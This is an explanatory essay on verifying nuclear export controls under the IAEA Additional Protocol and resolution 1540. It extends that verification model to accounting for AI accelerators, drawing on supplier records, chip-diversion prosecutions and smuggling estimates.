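Suppose a trading company asks manufacturers in three countries for pumps, valves and special steel, one item from each. Each manufacturer declines because the buyer is vague about the end use. Each has little to report on its own, but an analyst who sees all three enquiries may recognise that the items are for a weapons programme. The analyst may also recognise this before anything has shipped, whereas investigators found SCOPE's invoices only after the parts had left.

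By the end of 2007 the IAEA had approached some 20 states, and several were providing information. It promised them a high degree of confidentiality. This encourages companies to come forward, but it also means outsiders can't judge how often the companies' reports have exposed a secret programme. The work has continued. Between 2016 and 2021 Britain helped the agency improve its analysis of trade data, according to the UK government's *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards 2016-2021*.

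The agency's staff had proposed a broader arrangement, still voluntary, in which its Board of Governors would ask every member state for information on exports, refusals and enquiries, but the committee considering the idea could not agree on any recommendations. In 2009 the agency also did not regularly receive the notices of refused exports that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, send each other. And a company can report only the enquiries it finds suspicious, so SCOPE, by its own account, would have had nothing to report.

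### Resolution 1540

In April 2004, less than three months after Khan's televised confession, the Security Council adopted resolution 1540. Like resolution 1051 on exports to Iraq, it binds every state, including those outside the exporters' groups. It forbids states to help non-state actors (people or organisations acting without a state's lawful authority) obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. It also requires states to pass and enforce laws against attempts to obtain them and against financing such attempts.

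Each state must also account for and protect weapons-related materials, police its borders, and control exports, transit, transshipment and re-export. It must have controls on end users and penalties for violations. The Council asked states to report their progress to a new committee within six months.

These duties addressed a gap in Malaysia, where the police had found that no law covered the export of SCOPE's parts. They would have made less difference in South Africa, which already had a law against proliferation and prosecuted Wisser and Geiges under it. The authorities there had not known what Tradefin was building.

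The resolution requires "appropriate effective" controls but leaves each state to decide what that means. It does not require states to tell the IAEA about individual exports. Blackford (2005), who studied the Malaysian and South African cases, wrote that even with the resolution in force, the export control system's faults included weak implementation, poor enforcement and too little information sharing. Four years later, Tarvainen wrote that information from the resolution's implementation showed many national controls were still inadequate. Malaysia adopted comprehensive export controls in 2010, six years after the resolution required them.

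## Export reports under the IAEA Additional Protocol

Unlike resolution 1540, an Additional Protocol requires a government to tell the IAEA about individual exports of nuclear equipment and materials on a fixed list. The agency can compare these reports with what the buyer's government has declared. The rule dates from 1997 and grew out of what inspectors had learned in Iraq about how much a secret programme can import.

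### From the 1992 plan to the 1997 text

Exporting countries had kept lists of sensitive nuclear equipment since the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts sales of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing or processing enriched uranium or plutonium. A member may sell it to a country without nuclear weapons only if safeguards will apply to the material. A committee of exporters published a list of such equipment in 1974, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group published a slightly broader one in 1978. Officials call these trigger lists because selling anything on them triggers the demand for safeguards. Goodman and Stern write in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* that, under the committee's rules, the seller's government had to get an assurance from the buyer's government but did not have to tell the IAEA about the sale.

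The IAEA knew more about trade in uranium and plutonium than about trade in equipment. Countries under comprehensive safeguards already had to report their imports and exports of nuclear material. In 1974 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union promised to tell the agency about their exports of this material to countries without nuclear weapons, and France and China later did the same. The agency could then compare the exporter's report of a shipment with the importer's to find what one side had left out, a practice called transfer matching. It had no such pairs of reports for equipment.

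Iraq's secret nuclear programme had relied on foreign equipment and materials, including dual-use items that were on neither trigger list. In February 1992 the IAEA's staff proposed to the agency's Board of Governors that all states be required to report their nuclear exports and that the agency verify the reports. In June the staff dropped the proposal for verification but still wanted to require every state to report. The Board would not make reporting mandatory, but many of its members were willing to report voluntarily, and in February 1993 it endorsed a voluntary scheme.

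The scheme needed a list of reportable equipment, and the Board borrowed the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list "as a practical measure and for reasons of convenience only". The Board had to approve any later change to the list for reporting purposes, and it made two, in 1994 and 1996. In 1997 Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, acknowledged that the scheme was limited because not all states took part. Thirty-five states and the European Union were still formally committed to it in 2022, but few had submitted reports.

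Export reporting became compulsory through a wider reform of safeguards. In 1995 the IAEA divided its ideas for stronger safeguards into those it could carry out under its existing powers and those for which it wanted new legal authority. A committee of member states then negotiated a model text for the second group, which the Board approved on 15 May 1997 (Mayhew 2022, *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*). A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement can decline the protocol, but if it accepts, it must accept every measure. The nuclear-weapon states may choose which measures to apply. The United States, whose protocol has been in force since January 2009, adopted the full text but excluded activities and locations of direct national security significance.

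### What governments must report

Article 2.a.(ix) of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) requires the exporting government to report the identity and quantity of each listed item it exports, where in the receiving country the buyer intends to use it, and the actual or expected date of export. These reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The importing government has to report only if the agency asks it to confirm the exporting government's information, and it then has 60 days to respond.

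If a shipment leaves on 1 January, the report may not arrive until 30 May, 149 days later. If the agency asks the importing state to confirm it that same day, the answer is due by 29 July. By then the buyer could have installed the equipment months earlier. Unlike the advance notices for Iraq, these reports come too late for inspectors to meet the goods at the border, so they are mainly useful for checking declarations.

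States do not have to include the seller's name, the buyer's name or the price in their export reports, although the IAEA can ask for clarification. A procurement analyst would want all three, since Khan's suppliers often knew their customer only as a trading company in Dubai.

Annex II lists the reportable items in seven groups, which cover reactors, reactor materials such as heavy water, and several kinds of plant for making or processing nuclear fuel. Most entries apply only to goods designed or prepared for nuclear use. A steel vessel counts if its maker designed it to hold a reactor core, but an ordinary pressure vessel does not. A few entries have thresholds. For example, a government reports nuclear-grade graphite only if it exports more than 30 tonnes to one country within 12 months, and it decides for itself whether the graphite is for a reactor. Because each government counts only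 its own country's exports, a country could import more than 30 tonnes in total from several suppliers without any of it being reported.

Annex I lists 15 domestic activities, nearly all of them manufacturing, such as making reactor control rods or centrifuge rotor tubes. Committee members adopted Annex II with little debate but argued intensely over Annex I, especially over whether to include the production of tritium, a material used in advanced nuclear weapons. They left out tritium and three other materials, and the chairman suggested that the Board could add disputed items later.

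| | Annex I | Annex II |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Manufacturing and construction | Trade in equipment and non-nuclear materials |
| Who reports | The country where the work takes place | The exporting country; the importing country only on request |
| Content | Scale of operations at each location | Identity, quantity, intended location and date of each export |
| Timing | Within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, then yearly by 15 May | Within 60 days of the end of each quarter |
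| Where the agency may seek access | The place of manufacture | The place of use, once the importing government has identified it |

The two kinds of report are most useful together. If a factory can make 400 control rods a year and its government reports exports of 100, the agency can ask whether the country's own reactors need the other 300.

### Following one export

Suppose a company in one invented country, Northland, sells 6 tonnes of zirconium tubes for reactor fuel to a company in another, Southland. Both countries have protocols in force. The tubes leave in February. By 30 May, Northland's government reports the shipment and names a fuel plant in Southland as the place of use.

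The agency asks Southland to confirm the import, and Southland confirms 4 tonnes. The missing 2 tonnes may have travelled separately, a clerk may have overlooked them, or Southland may be hiding them. Transfer matching exposed the difference only because Northland reported the full amount. If Northland had reported nothing, the agency would have had no report to ask Southland about, and Southland would have had no duty to mention the tubes. For equipment, matching is therefore much better at finding an importer's omissions than an exporter's.

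Open trade data can partly make up for this. Suppose published customs figures show that Northland exported 9 tonnes of zirconium products to Southland in the same quarter. The extra 3 tonnes may be tubes that Northland failed to report, or ordinary industrial goods, since customs categories are broader than the entries in Annex II. Goodman and Stern write that if nuclear-related exports appeared in trade data but not in a government's reports, the agency would treat this as an inconsistency to resolve.

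Analysts also compare the purchase with Southland's declared programme. If its reactors need only 2 tonnes of tubes a year, analysts would have reason to question an import of 6 tonnes, even if it were fully confirmed. Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Panel Discussion*, note that such comparisons may show that a state is buying or making more than its declared nuclear activities require. Buyers sometimes have innocent reasons to overbuy, as Iraq's history showed, so the excess would justify further investigation but would not prove a violation.

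The IAEA official responsible for Southland can then write to its government. One article of the protocol lets the agency ask Southland to amplify or clarify a report, and another covers questions and inconsistencies that might lead to a visit. The agency must give Southland a chance to explain before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Even then, the agency may not draw a conclusion until Southland has had that chance.

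If the explanation is unconvincing, inspectors can ask to visit, normally with at least 24 hours' written notice. Southland must let them into the fuel plant because it is a declared nuclear site. If Southland has named a warehouse elsewhere as the place of use, it could say that it was unable to provide access there, but it would then have to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. Inspectors at such a warehouse may look around, take environmental samples and examine production and shipping records. Southland can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, as long as the agency can still answer its question.

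In this case the shipping records show that the other 2 tonnes arrived in March and that an official counted only the first delivery. The agency tells Southland the result within 30 days of establishing it.

Most exports will never go through all these steps. The protocol forbids the agency to verify the information "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors visit selectively or when they have a particular question. According to Goodman and Stern, who work at the US State Department and a US national laboratory, cross-checks have helped find anomalies. Trade and procurement data have also helped the agency work out when certain activities started or stopped, and some of the resulting timelines contradicted other information it had received. Goodman and Stern give no names or numbers, so it is hard to judge how much these successes owed to the compulsory reports rather than to other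 data.

### Importers without a protocol

If Southland has no protocol, Northland must still report the tubes, because its duty covers exports to every country. The agency would learn about the sale without Southland telling it. It could compare the amount with the facilities Southland had declared under its basic safeguards agreement, but it could not use the protocol to demand that Southland confirm the import or to visit the place of use.

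Saudi Arabia may soon provide a real case of export reports being used to check a state's declarations. In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* described a planned US-Saudi agreement on civil nuclear cooperation, which American lawmakers have yet to approve. Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but has not signed an Additional Protocol. A separate inspection text would allow visits at short notice, but only to declared sites. If American companies sell Saudi Arabia equipment listed in Annex II, the US government will normally have to report it to the IAEA. The agency would then have some independent evidence to check Saudi declarations against, but none about purchases from suppliers whose governments do not report.

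A missing protocol is therefore more damaging in the exporting country than in the importing country. If only the importer lacks a protocol, the agency still receives the exporter's report, but if only the exporter lacks one, nobody has to report the sale.

According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force also had Additional Protocols in force on 30 June 2025. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) records that Guinea and Somalia brought protocols into force in 2026, which would raise the total to 146 if nothing else has changed.

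Some important states are outside the Additional Protocol, including a couple that Sevini and colleagues counted as having substantial nuclear fuel activities. Iran agreed to apply a protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in 2021. In September 2026 the European Union was still urging Syria, whose past nuclear activities remain unexplained, to accept one.

A protocol alone also does not settle whether a country has undeclared nuclear activities. By June 2026 the IAEA had concluded for 75 states that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use, a finding it calls the "broader conclusion". It was still evaluating another 63 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol.

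### What the reports leave out

The list in Annex II is more than 30 years old. Goodman and Stern trace it to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of April 1994, while Sevini and colleagues give October 1995. Both dates have some basis, because the Board had adopted the 1994 version for the voluntary scheme, then changed the graphite entry in 1996 to match the 1995 version.

The exporters have kept revising their own list, which reached its fourteenth revision in 2019. Sevini and colleagues identify ten additions missing from Annex II, among them heat exchangers and neutron detectors for reactors and special valves for enrichment plants. The exporters had added four of the ten by the end of 1997, so the annex was out of date almost as soon as the Board approved it. A member of the exporters' group must control exports of the listed heat exchangers but does not have to report them to the IAEA.

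Some Annex II entries, such as those for plants that make reactor fuel, describe equipment only in general terms, so two governments could reasonably disagree about whether to report the same machine. Governments also sometimes omit parts of larger plants because they do not think parts need reporting. They may omit components for laboratory or pilot projects for the same reason, although an undeclared programme might begin with such a project.

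Annex II does not cover technology, meaning designs and technical knowledge, although the suppliers' list already covered it in 1995. Khan's customers bought designs as well as machines, and a drawing sent by email would not have appeared in any export report.

The reporting scheme's biggest omission is dual-use goods. The suppliers' group drew up a separate list of these goods in 1992 in response to Iraq, but the Board based the scheme on the trigger list alone. Governments therefore do not have to report many of the kinds of purchase that had prompted the reform. For example, they would not have to report the aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy in 2001, because tubes made for rockets are not designed for nuclear use.

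During the negotiations, IAEA official Richard Hooper distinguished between indicators that prove a process for producing nuclear material exists and those that only suggest one. A reactor pressure vessel has one plausible use, while a precision machine tool has hundreds, and most exports of such tools are irrelevant to a nuclear inspector. Adding every dual-use item would give analysts many more reports, each of them weaker evidence, which was also a problem with UNSCOM's lists for Iraq. A short selection of dual-use goods would be more manageable, and Sevini and colleagues note that the drafters deliberately worded the title of Annex II so that the Board could add some later.

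The reports also leave out refused sales. Article 2.a.(ix) covers exports, so a government that blocks a suspicious order has nothing to report, and the agency depends on voluntary reports of such attempts. Sevini, Idinger and colleagues (2014) suggest in *States’ Reporting of Annex II Exports (AP)* that governments could volunteer other licensing information that would help the agency evaluate a state.

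### Would the rule have exposed Khan's network?

Countries were still adopting Additional Protocols while Khan was supplying Libya. Sweden, for example, ratified its protocol in 2000 but did not implement it until April 2004, when every EU member had ratified. This was six months after the seizure of the BBC China. A fair test of the rule itself should therefore assume that every country along the supply routes had a protocol in force and reported everything its officials knew.

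| Place | Goods for Libya | What the authorities knew | Likely export report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Centrifuges and surplus parts | Unclear; Pakistan never let the IAEA question Khan | None, whether officials were unaware or involved |
| Malaysia | Casings and other centrifuge parts | The maker said it thought they were for the oil and gas industry; no law covered the exports | None, or one that named Dubai |
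| Switzerland | Housings for centrifuge motors | Almost nothing before Libya's disclosure | None, or one that named Turkey |
| Turkey | Assembled motors and electronics | Exporters gave false end-user certificates | None, or one that named Dubai |
| Dubai | Parts made elsewhere | The BBC China's manifest listed used machine parts | None |
| South Africa | A 200-ton system of pipes and controls | Nothing about the system until the investigation | None, because it never left the country |

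Even with protocols everywhere, the agency would probably have received no report that named both centrifuge equipment and Libya.

A report could have been useful without naming Libya. If Malaysia had told the IAEA that a local company was sending thousands of centrifuge casings to Dubai, the agency would have had an obvious reason to ask why, because Dubai had no declared enrichment plant. The first of the four consignments left Malaysia in December 2002, so one correctly identified shipment could have started an investigation almost a year before the seizure. Under the quarterly deadline, the report would have been due by 1 March 2003.

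The parts were hard to identify. Even after the seizure, Malaysia's nuclear licensing experts could not identify them from photographs, and customs officials would probably not have done better. A government with enrichment specialists and a licensing system might have recognised the parts, but only if someone had shown the specialists the order.

The manufacturing declarations would not have helped much. Annex I covers the making of rotor tubes, so Malaysia should have declared the neighbouring workshop that made them, but only if it knew what the tubes were. The 15 activities in Annex I do not include making casings, motors or pipework, so a complete South African declaration could still have left out the system in Johan Meyer's factory. The annexes also would not have covered the ordinary aluminium that Bikar Metal Asia sold for the parts.

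A better argument for the rule is that it might have changed what governments knew. Blix said in 1997 that a protocol would oblige a state to have some form of export control, if only to learn what was crossing its borders. If Malaysia had needed such controls in 2001 to meet its reporting duty, SCOPE might have had to find out what Urs Tinner's drawings were for before it shipped anything.

Some evidence supports this indirect effect. Rockwood's *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (2018) surveyed 20 countries that had protocols, some with large nuclear industries and others with almost none. The countries reported better import and export controls among the benefits. However, the governments were assessing themselves, and better controls might still have missed a workshop whose staff believed they were serving the oil industry.

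The reporting rule would have been more likely to reveal the uranium conversion plant that Libya bought in the 1980s, because Annex II now covers such plants. If the manufacturers' government had known the destination at the time and had to report the sale, the IAEA might have learned about the plant two decades before Libya admitted to it.

### The dispute over updating the annexes

The negotiators expected the annexes to change. Under Article 16.b, the Board can amend either one on the advice of a working group of experts, and the amendment takes effect four months later. It applies to every protocol at once, so countries do not report from different lists. In the 1996 negotiations, some governments wanted individual states or the agency's full membership to approve amendments, but others feared that this would be too slow. Belgium proposed the compromise that any member state may send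 experts to the working group but the Board decides.

By 2023 nobody had used the procedure for amending the annexes. The IAEA's staff had suggested a review in 2006, but the committee that considered it met six times over two years and could not agree on any recommendations, on this or any other subject. There is little sign of change since then. The European Union's June 2026 statement welcomed new protocols and called for stronger safeguards but did not mention any amendment to the annexes, which it would probably have welcomed if there had been one.

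Supporters of an update argue that the agency is missing information about ordinary nuclear trade. Companies are developing small modular reactors and other designs that the drafters did not have in mind in the 1990s, so a list written for older plants will cover less of what these companies sell. Sevini and colleagues think it would be relatively easy to align Annex II with the suppliers' group's current list. They also stress that the annexes belong to the IAEA, so the Board could add anything relevant to safeguards, whether or not the suppliers' group controls it.

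Some governments worry that a longer list would force them to change their own laws. The countries in Rockwood's survey had already needed new legislation for their protocols, as well as more staff and money, and training for companies and research institutes. They still judged that the benefits outweighed the burden, and almost all reported fewer inspection visits afterwards. The survey included only countries that had accepted a protocol, so it is weaker evidence about those that are still reluctant.

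Politics is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Many IAEA members do not belong to the suppliers' group and had no part in writing its list. The Board's 1993 remark about convenience suggests that some were uneasy about adopting it even then. The working group would normally decide by consensus, which gives a few determined opponents a good chance of blocking a change. According to Sevini and colleagues, the agency's staff and its member states would each prefer the other to act first.

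The case for adding the ten missing items looks stronger than the objections. Members of the suppliers' group already control these exports, so their governments should have most of the information they would need to report. Countries outside the group would have more to do, but those that export no such equipment would have little to report. The case for adding dual-use goods is less clear, because the extra reports would cost more to produce and analyse, and most would concern innocent sales.

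Sevini and colleagues recommend starting with informal technical talks among a few countries that own the relevant technology, then including more countries, and setting up the formal working group only near the end. Goodman and Stern suggest reviving the voluntary scheme, which still exists and has its own procedure for changing its list. Willing exporters could report the newer items first, and the agency could show other members what it had learned from those reports. The Board took similar steps when, after rejecting compulsory reports, it accepted voluntary ones in 1993 and made reporting part of the protocol in 1997.

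## Accounting for AI accelerators from supplier records

No international inspectorate receives export reports on AI accelerators, although several proposals would create them. An inspectorate for AI hardware would probably have to begin as UNSCOM did in Iraq, with the sales records of foreign companies. It would have far fewer companies to ask, because a handful of firms, led by Nvidia, design most of the world's accelerators, whereas UNMOVIC counted more than 200 major suppliers to Iraq's weapons programmes. Contract manufacturers make the chips, and companies such as Super Micro Computer build them into servers, often eight to a machine. The servers go to cloud companies, AI developers and universities, sometimes through distributors and resellers.

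AI accelerators are far more numerous than the missiles Iraq imported. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate that the leading designers have supplied the equivalent of 20 million H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Broadcom takes a little over two hours to ship as many chips as the total number of Scud missiles Iraq imported.

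| | Growth media | Scud missiles | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | About 39 tonnes imported in 1988 | 819 | About 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide |
| How inspectors can identify them | Labels on drums | Serial numbers on engines | Serial numbers on chips and servers |
| What happens after delivery | Production uses them up | Firing destroys them | Owners use, move, resell or rent them out for years |
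| Sources outside the sellers' records | Home-made media | Iraqi-built missiles | Domestic chips and computing rented abroad |

Chips also differ in speed. The case figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that Nvidia's older A100 has about a third of the computing power of an H100, and the newer B200 about two and a half times as much as an H100. One invoice for 1,000 accelerators could therefore cover about eight times as much computing power as another. Customs papers may record only the number and value of the servers, so inspectors would need the seller's file to learn which chips were inside.

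The missing growth media limited how much agent Iraq could have made. Chips, however, can be reused, so the number missing limits how fast hidden work can go but not how much can be done in total.

### A balance with 45,000 chips missing

In an invented case, supplier records show that a country has received 1,000,000 accelerators. Its government declares that 930,000 are present and documents another 25,000 that their owners have retired or re-exported:

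*1,000,000 − 930,000 − 25,000 = 45,000 unaccounted for*

The gap is 4.5 per cent, slightly more than the margin that remained in UNMOVIC's accounting for Iraq's growth media. A gap of this size could matter a great deal for accelerators.

Assume that each missing chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly the speed of an H100 in a number format common in training. Assume also that a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, a share known as utilisation, and lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

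*45,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations*

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had used under 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In three months, the missing chips could therefore do more than enough computing for such a model.

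The next table shows how many chips a hidden run would need under the same assumptions. To rule out the run from the count alone, inspectors would have to get the unexplained gap below that number.

| Size of the run | Duration | Chips needed | Share of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 90 days | 32,150 | 3.2% |
| 10²⁶ operations | One year | 7,930 | 0.8% |
| 10²⁵ operations | 90 days | 3,215 | 0.3% |
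| 10²⁵ operations | One year | 793 | 0.08% |

The required precision also rises with the size of the country's stock. In a country with 5 million accelerators, 32,150 chips would be only 0.6 per cent of the total.

The smaller runs in the table matter for current policy. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large AI developers cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some capable models, and he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If algorithms keep improving, the same 45,000 chips will be able to train a better model each year, and inspectors will need a more precise chip count to rule out such a run.

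In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the reasoning that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities require. He also noted that the disclosure covered "most" Claude models, so the largest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

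Nesov's caution is reasonable, but the disclosure still weakens the case for relying on a chip count. It means that if inspectors could not account for even some figure under 5 per cent of a country's million accelerators, they could not rule out a secret training run on the scale of some frontier models.

This doesn't mean such a run is likely. The figures cover the training of finished models, and a secret project would also need computing for experiments, unless it could copy methods others had already developed. It would also have to bring the chips together and connect them. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 45,000 would need up to about 31.5 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide in an ordinary office building. If the missing chips had instead gone to 225 buyers with 200 each, none could complete the run alone in 90 days.

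### Bookkeeping errors as large as the gap

Ordinary errors can easily be as large as this gap of 45,000 chips, so analysts who assumed that the missing chips were hidden would repeat the mistake US intelligence agencies made about Iraq in 2002.

Delivery dates alone could explain most of them. If the country had received its 1,000,000 accelerators at a steady rate over two years, about 42,000 would have arrived each month. If the sellers counted a chip when it left the factory and the government counted it a month later, when a technician switched it on, the two totals would differ by about 42,000 even if everyone reported honestly. Inspectors would need to agree on a common cut-off date and list what was in transit on that day.

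Warranty replacements are another likely source of error. If manufacturers replace 2 per cent of the chips and record the replacements as new sales, the total supplied will be 20,000 too high until someone subtracts the returns.

A published estimate has already contained an error of this size. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group found it had not subtracted the software company Oracle's chips from its estimate for "other" owners. This had inflated its worldwide total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 per cent.

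Inspectors with access to company files should be able to count chips more accurately than Epoch AI, which relies largely on public information. Nvidia publishes its revenue but does not consistently break down its sales by chip, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI therefore infers the number of each model from revenue, prices and the company's comments on earnings. Inspectors could ask for the number of units of each model, with serial numbers. They could then look for a particular missing chip among other customers' repair records and resales, much as UNSCOM matched Scud wreckage to the supplier's list.

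### The diversion cases

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Prosecutors have since brought several cases over alleged attempts to evade them. These cases concern breaches of national export law, and China has not agreed to forgo the chips, but they are the best available evidence on how accelerators go missing and which records reveal it.

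The largest case involves servers worth about $2.5 billion. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert the servers to China from about October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

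According to the indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, the company that bought the servers "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many. UNSCOM had drawn a similar inference when it compared Iraq's imports of growth media with what its hospitals used. Investigators who have the seller's figures and know the size of the buyer's data centres can compare purchases with capacity without tracing shipments.

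The case also shows how someone might falsify an inspection. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, prosecutors allege that the inspectors had seen non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. Prosecutors also cite a recording from that December in which Sun and others allegedly swapped serial-number stickers on the eve of a US government inspection. If the allegations are true, counting boxes and reading labels would not be enough to establish that 930,000 chips were present. Inspectors would have to run at least a random sample of the machines and read the serial numbers stored in the hardware.

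Other American cases are smaller, but the alleged methods resemble those used by Iraq and the Khan network. In October 2026 prosecutors charged a Californian technology company owner with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) quotes a prosecutor's allegation that he used false paperwork and shipped through third countries. EconoTimes describes a Florida case in which the supposed buyer was an estate agency that had never completed a property deal. In a Los Angeles case, the papers named Malaysia or Singapore and appeared valid when the goods left. In a Houston case, a warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that did not exist.

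Export papers alone would not have revealed these schemes. Investigators also needed company registers, recordings, or evidence from the supposed destination. Such evidence can be hard to get. When Singapore charged three men with fraud in March 2025, its government knew that servers from the United States had gone on to Malaysia, but not where they had ended up, according to Fortune (2025). Prosecutors in Taiwan were more specific when they charged nine people in August 2026, and alleged that 74 of 130 servers had entered China.

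Customs officers sometimes catch a shipment in transit. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers on their way from one Asian country to another. The sender had declared them as electrical components, a description as plausible as the "used machine parts" declared on the BBC China.

Journalists have also drawn up what amounts to a material balance for a single company. According to reporting by Bloomberg that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites:

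*136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued = 50,000 unaccounted for*

The gap is 37 per cent, far larger than in the invented case, but it doesn't establish that the chips went to China. They might have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia had not visited, and Epoch AI considered it possible that none had reached China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. That is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show where the chips are.

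### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the computing power located in China and 3 per cent of the world's. It is also smaller than the bookkeeping error Epoch AI corrected in its worldwide total that April.

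The group estimated the number in two ways. In one, it started with the alleged diversions, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total, and reduced that figure because some allegations might be false and some chips might never have arrived. It then adjusted for undiscovered cases by assuming that investigators and journalists had detected about 25 per cent of all diversion, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent. The resulting median was about 530,000.

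The assumed detection rate makes an enormous difference. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases really did reach China:

*150,000 ÷ 0.80 = 187,500*

*150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000*

*150,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,500,000*

Epoch AI based its central rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. The total from known cases is also uncertain. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 per cent of it, and the Super Micro indictment explicitly claims that only $510 million worth of servers reached China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

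The other method started with the Chinese market. Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who imported chips without a broker. This gave a median of about 700,000. Much of the evidence on sellers came from journalists and from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. CNAS inferred a stock of around 100,000 H100s but called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

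Earlier estimates are broadly consistent with Epoch AI's. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But the agreement only weakly confirms Epoch AI's estimate, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed several CNAS assumptions for its market estimate.

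National trade statistics provide more independent evidence. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz applied transfer matching to public Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Importers in China probably had less reason than exporters in Malaysia to mislead their own customs service, since selling the restricted chips is legal in China.

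Part of the $3.2 billion difference may have an innocent explanation. If a server travels through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record Hong Kong as the destination while China records Malaysia as the origin. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. The difference is a good reason to ask Malaysian exporters for their invoices, but inspectors could not convert it directly into a number of accelerators.

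More detailed public records show much smaller quantities. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.5 per cent of the amount alleged in the Super Micro case. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips in just over six months. It counted only chips named in the documents and considers its totals almost certainly too low, so such records are better for finding routes and buyers than for estimating totals.

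All of these estimates depend on a fairly open market. If China joined an agreement that limited accelerators, it would presumably have to make undeclared sales illegal, and sellers would stop advertising. Inspectors would gain legal access to records but lose much of the evidence that journalists now collect by posing as customers or just asking.

### Where a chip is and who uses it

Even a perfect count would show only that the chips existed and where they were. An accelerator can be used to forecast the weather, answer customers' questions or train a frontier model, and it looks the same to a visitor in each case. UNSCOM's inspectors had the same problem at Iraq's Al Dawrah vaccine plant.

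In the invented case, the 930,000 declared chips could do about twenty times as much computing as the 45,000 missing ones. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 3.5 per cent of the declared chips for 90 days. Inspectors could verify a limit on the number of chips largely by counting them, but a government could break a limit on training runs using only declared chips, and the material balance would still be zero.

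Renting further weakens the link between possession and use. A supplier's records may lead inspectors to a data centre, but the person using its chips could be in another country. Epoch AI left such use out of its smuggling estimate because current US export controls generally permit it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish the figure. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), most of it from rented and domestic chips.

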